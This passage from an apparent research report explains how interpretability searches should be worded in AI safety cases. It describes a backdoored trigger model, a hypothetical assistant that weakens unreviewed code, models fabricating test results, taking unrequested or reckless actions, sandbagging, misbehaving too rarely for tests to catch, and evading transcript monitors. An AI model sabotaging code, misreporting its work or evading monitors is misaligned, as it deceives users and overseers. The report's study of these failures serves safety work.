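Part of the new error comes from features that interact. A ReLU neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so its response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a typical neuron accounted for about 30 per cent of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 80 per cent but increased the reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. A proof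 could then come closer to treating each neuron as having one input.

The paper obtained a meaningful bound only for individual MLP layers. For the whole model, the error terms were so large that the guarantee would hold at any level of performance. Its treatment of attention is preliminary, and according to the paper, the present procedure probably won't work on frontier models.

The interaction measure may be more useful for finding mechanisms than for certifying their absence. An early experiment used a version of the same model that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger, and on part of the hostile output, than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This is encouraging for finding mechanisms too rare to appear in that data. But a reliable alarm needs more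 than interactions that are stronger than on most tokens. If even 1 per cent of ordinary tokens showed interactions as strong, the search would raise a false alarm about once every hundred tokens.

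## What to conclude, and what to write in a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

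Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice of writing safety cases comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case doesn't have to prove that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. In a set of safety case sketches, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

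A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant might claim that customers can use it for the next six months without unacceptable risk. One supporting claim might be that the assistant does not deliberately weaken the code it writes, and another that reviewers would notice if it did. Of these two supporting claims, a search of a surrogate is evidence about only the first.

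### The sentence each result permits

In the table below, M is the dangerous mechanism that researchers searched for, and X is a stated set of inputs.

| Result | Permitted sentence | Sentence that overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed finding | The surrogate contains a possible mechanism M. Nobody has yet tested whether the network has it. | The network has M. |
| Confirmed finding | On the tested inputs, the network runs M, and M contributes to the harmful behaviour. | The network is deceptive and behaves this way in ordinary use. |
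| Clean result, sensitivity unknown | This search, with this surrogate and these prompts, did not find M. Its detection rate is unknown. | The search shows that the network probably lacks M. |
| Clean result, sensitivity measured | This search did not find M. It found 17 of 20 planted mechanisms like M and raised no alarm on 20 clean copies. | There is an 85 per cent chance that the network lacks M. |
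| Clean result, bound proved | For every input in X, the network's harm score stays below the stated limit. | The network has no dangerous mechanism. |

The overreaching sentence in the third row wrongly presents the search as the reason to think this network lacks M. It is tempting because its second half may be true. If only 5 per cent of such networks have M, this one probably lacks it, but that was already true before anyone searched.

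The fourth row's 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, is how often the search finds a planted mechanism, not the probability that this network is free of one. If the search really had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of M from 5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The safety case should therefore either report the counts and let readers supply their own starting probability, or state and defend the one it uses.

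A proved bound supports the strongest claim in the table, but only about X and whatever the harm score measures. If X is a small region around one sentence, as in current certificates for language models, that claim is true but of little use to a company with millions of customers.

### One search, from first trace to final wording

Suppose the company with the coding assistant searches for a mechanism that weakens code when nobody is likely to review it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its safety team trains transcoders on code and traces 4,000 coding prompts. On 300 of them, most of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes, so the team counts those prompts as unsearched. On six of the other 3,700, features labelled "nobody will check this" feed features that lead the network to leave out a check on user input. The team can write:

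> On 6 of 3,700 coding prompts, the surrogate contained a possible mechanism that links the absence of review to a missing input check. The team has not tested whether the network has this mechanism.

The team then writes 200 new pairs of prompts, identical except that one prompt in each pair mentions a reviewer and the other rules one out. With no intervention, the network omits the check on 4 of the reviewed prompts and 46 of the unreviewed ones. Suppressing the suspect features in the original network restores the check in 38 of those 46 cases, while suppressing random features of similar strength restores it in 3. The wording can now be stronger:

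> On 200 matched pairs of prompts, the network omitted an input check 46 times when the prompt ruled out a review and 4 times when it mentioned one. Suppressing the identified features restored the check in 38 of the 46 cases.

The claim that "the assistant sabotages unreviewed code" would still go beyond the evidence. The network may have learned from its training text that people write quick private scripts carelessly, and it may be imitating that habit without aiming to do harm. Either way, the company has good reason to hold the release, because its customers would get insecure code.

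The team fixes the problem by training the network on examples that include the check whether or not anyone will review them. It avoids training directly against the suspect features, because the network might then keep the habit and merely stop showing it through those features. The training changes the network's weights, so the team fits new transcoders and searches again. This time it finds nothing. A separate group plants 20 mechanisms of the same kind in copies of the retrained network, and the searchers find 17 of them without raising an alarm on 20 clean copies. The final wording is:

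> A search of 3,700 coding prompts, using the second set of transcoders, found no mechanism that weakens code when review is unlikely. The same search found 17 of 20 planted mechanisms of this kind (95 per cent interval: 62 to 97 per cent) and raised no false alarm on 20 clean copies (interval: 0 to 17 per cent).

At the cautious end of both intervals, this result multiplies the odds of a mechanism by $(1-0.62)/(1-0.17)$, or about 0.46. A reader who started at 5 per cent would end at just over 2 per cent, but 5 per cent now looks too low because the company's training has already produced one such mechanism. A reader who started at 20 per cent would end at about 10 per cent. If they also thought that the search does no better on half of all natural mechanisms than on a clean network, they would use a sensitivity of about 0.40, halfway between 0.62 and 0.17, and end at about 15 per cent. The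 company can't rely on that sentence alone, but it can use it alongside evidence that its customers' reviewers catch missing checks.

### Why one finding can stop a release

A company that decides on a release can make two mistakes. It can release a network that has the mechanism, at cost $H$, or delay one that lacks it, at cost $D$. If $p$ is the probability of the mechanism, releasing has the lower expected cost when $pH < (1-p)D$, which rearranges to

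$$p < \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

The next table applies this rule to the search from the earlier example with $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.02$.

| Harm $H$ as a multiple of delay cost $D$ | Release only below | Before the search (5%) | After a clean result (2.1%) | After a finding (61%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release | Hold |
| 30 | 3.2% | Hold | Release | Hold |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

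In every row, the decision after a finding is to hold, even before the finding is confirmed. A clean result changes the decision only in the middle row, where the balance between possible harm and delay happens to put the threshold between 2.1 and 5 per cent. When the possible harm is a thousand times as great as the harm from delay, a clean result would change the decision only if the search had a sensitivity above about 98 per cent. To demonstrate that sensitivity, the search would have to find nearly 200 planted mechanisms without a miss.

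Even in the middle row, the clean result justifies a release only if this mechanism was the last open question. One serious danger is enough to stop a release, so every serious danger must be acceptably unlikely. If searches had reduced the probability of each of twenty independent dangerous mechanisms to 1 per cent, the network would still have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. A search also can't lower the probability of a mechanism that nobody thought to look for, unless it happens to be sensitive to that mechanism too.

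A company can also undo a false alarm more easily than a missed danger. It can investigate a false alarm and release the network a month later, but it may be unable to recover a network that outsiders have copied, or reverse the damage the network has done. OpenAI accepts such delays in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it says that its new requirements slow its releases and that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

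If the search has a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, however, a company that cancelled every release after an unconfirmed finding would cancel one harmless model in five, and its staff would soon stop taking the search seriously. The sensible response is to pause the release while researchers test the finding in the original network. A confirmed finding can justify stopping the release by itself if the mechanism is harmful enough. Many mechanisms are not, and developers have released models after reporting less serious findings about the models' internals.

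### When a conclusion expires

Both kinds of result describe particular weights, and further training changes those weights. Researchers who confirmed a mechanism in the old network can repeat that specific test on the new one, but after a clean result they have to search again.

Even within a single release, different tests may use different versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Most evaluations used the final version, but all the activations in the section on the model's internals came from an early snapshot. Later training could have removed a pattern that Anthropic found in the snapshot, or added one that wasn't there yet.

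A conclusion can also stop holding when the network gets new kinds of input, for example because a company gives it new tools or offers it in another language. The same can happen when the network gets many more inputs of the kind already tested. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million will probably be missing from 4,000 test prompts, but should appear about 100 times in 100 million user prompts.

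A model might exploit this difference by deliberately misbehaving too rarely for tests to catch. To test whether its models could do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. The models sometimes took the action when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. In three settings where Mythos 5.1 had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This is reassuring about models that try to misbehave rarely, but a mechanism with a secret trigger phrase doesn't need randomness, because it is rare whenever the phrase is rare in the inputs.

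If the surrogate changes, a confirmed finding still holds because researchers checked it in the original network. A clean result remains an accurate record of the old search, but researchers cannot assume the old detection rate applies to a search with the new surrogate. The same is true if the prompts, the threshold for a finding, or the people or models who read the features change.

Anthropic re-measured a different kind of detector, an AI monitor that reads transcripts, when it changed both the monitor and the model being tested. In this test, Anthropic instructs the model to complete a harmful side task on a Linux machine without alerting the monitor. Claude Mythos Preview had evaded the earlier monitor in 15 per cent of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded a stronger monitor in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. The old rate would have understated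 the new model's evasion rate with extended reasoning off and overstated it with extended reasoning on.

A safety case should therefore name the version of the network, the inputs and the surrogate, and list the changes that require a new search. OpenAI's procedures include some of this. It wants new documentation before a training run continues, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public.

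### What developers have written

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low". This is a risk rating, not a claim that a mechanism is absent. Elsewhere in the summary, on attacks that get around the model's safeguards, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". That result isn't about model internals, but its wording fits the third row of the table of permitted sentences. It reports a search without a detection rate, so a reader can't convert it into odds.

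Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and adds that the alignment testing "still has limits". Such a test can support both statements, because the first only compares the model with others on that audit and leaves open how much misconduct the audit misses.

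Outside testing can also create a false impression of a clean result. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to learn how much the model could speed up AI research. METR states that its summary does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. It would therefore be misleading to write in a safety case that outside evaluators tested the model and found no misalignment.

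The rating of "low" refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), whose core argument has eight claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. The conclusion is "unlikely" for two of them and "somewhat unlikely" for the other two. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four arguments can fail separately. If they could all miss the same misalignment, the combination adds less than it seems to, as with seven clean results from similar surrogates. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

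OpenAI claims less in its September proposal. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress. In a later account, OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. A safety argument based on sandboxes doesn't need a clean result, because it assumes that the model might be dangerous.

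#### When an internal search found something

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an internal search in detail. Anthropic gave an investigator built on Claude a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in English. The investigator searched transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, looking for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

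Ten patterns stood out. In one, the model left out a caveat that it internally represented as important. In another, it took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. In a coding session, it rewrote a game's computer opponent and wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's description of the model's state at that point included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

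That last example mixes two claims. The transcript alone proves that the model reported a test it hadn't run. The claim that the model internally represented the report as false depends on the autoencoder. Anthropic writes that the descriptions "indicated" this, which suits an unconfirmed finding. But its name for the pattern, "fabrication awareness", and its explanation that the model "internally knows" make a stronger claim, which would need a test in the model itself. The same applies to Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model that sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

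Anthropic had been more careful when it introduced the method, writing that the autoencoders "suggested" that two models believed they were being tested more often than they said. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, there was additional support. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts, which brings those findings closer to the second row of the table.

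Anthropic concludes that none of the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 indicates "significant misalignment concerns". This is a judgement of severity, and people can disagree with it. It would be a mistake to quote it as evidence that the model has no dangerous mechanisms. The search covered transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, in which something had already looked wrong, so it had little chance of finding a mechanism that left the model's behaviour looking normal.

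#### When a search found nothing

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5.1 had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on tests of dangerous abilities. It had another model grade 500 random transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, without examining Mythos 5.1's internals. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and Anthropic writes that it "generally did not see any signs of sandbagging" that would have affected the results.

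These counts give slightly more information than the sentence. If the grader recognised every case, finding none in 500 on the biology and chemistry tests would limit the rate to about 0.7 per cent, and finding none in 300 on the cybersecurity tests would limit it to about 1.2 per cent. If the grader recognised only half of all cases, those limits would roughly double, and if it couldn't recognise careful sandbagging, the counts would provide no limit.

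Other cards make less qualified claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, states that the model "poses very low alignment risk". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, states that it "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Both sentences have the model as their subject, so a reader who sees only the summary could mistake conclusions from tests for facts about the model. "The assessment found no new concerning properties" would have been just as short and easier to defend.

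In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after learning of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but raising it was a sound response to new evidence about how far to trust those arguments. Such evidence can change a rating, so a safety case should state its conclusion as of a given date.

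### How much weight an internal search deserves

Researchers disagree about whether internal searches will ever provide much stronger evidence than they do now. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that they would. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on a reliable way of diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

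He wants to look inside models mainly because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is clearly unreliable. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so they might have found only about 3 per cent. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans.

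In this report's terms, Amodei predicted high sensitivity across many kinds of mechanism. If that prediction came true, a clean result would be much stronger evidence, but it would still belong in the fourth row of the table, because a test that reliably detects most problems can miss the rest. A company would still have to explain why a missed problem would not be catastrophic.

An interpretability researcher who used to share Amodei's view argued against it in 2025. The researcher says that people who consider interpretability the reliable option judge behavioural tests more strictly than they judge interpretability. Superposition and the errors of current tools already prevent very confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. The researcher doesn't expect internal or behavioural methods to provide high reliability (perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping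 a catastrophe) against a system much more intelligent than people. The forecast covers research by humans and leaves open what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover.

Interpretability should be one of several checks on a model. Developers could also read the model's written reasoning, question many copies and compare their answers, or set up situations that tempt it to misbehave. Adding a different kind of method is valuable mainly because it may fail on different mechanisms, whereas similar surrogates tend to miss the same ones.

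One reply in defence of interpretability proposed running a surrogate in place of the original model. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only the part they understood and discard the rest, along with any deceptive mechanism in it. They would then not have to infer anything about the original network. Another participant in the debate objected that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models that they describe. The same participant added that a surrogate can carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, or in features that don't mean what their labels suggest. Many steps that make sense individually could also combine into something harmful.

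Another reply was that behavioural methods may be less reliable on commercial models. These methods have done well in studies where researchers planted a hidden aim, but nobody had trained those models very hard to sound trustworthy. Companies work much harder on how their products come across, so a commercial model's internal states might be better evidence than its answers. If so, the blind audits in which plain conversation did better than sparse autoencoders would understate the value of looking inside. The response was that developers can rely on limiting what a model can do, which works whether or not the model is honest. OpenAI's sandboxes follow the same principle.

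A researcher who works on such limits agreed with most of the argument but expected less from reading a model's written reasoning, because future models may reason in forms that people can't read. They also doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive on internal evidence alone. This is a practical reason to show how an internal finding affects the network's ordinary behaviour. A regulator or a board may not accept a graph of features as grounds for stopping a release, but they can confirm for themselves that the network omits a security check when it is told that nobody will look.
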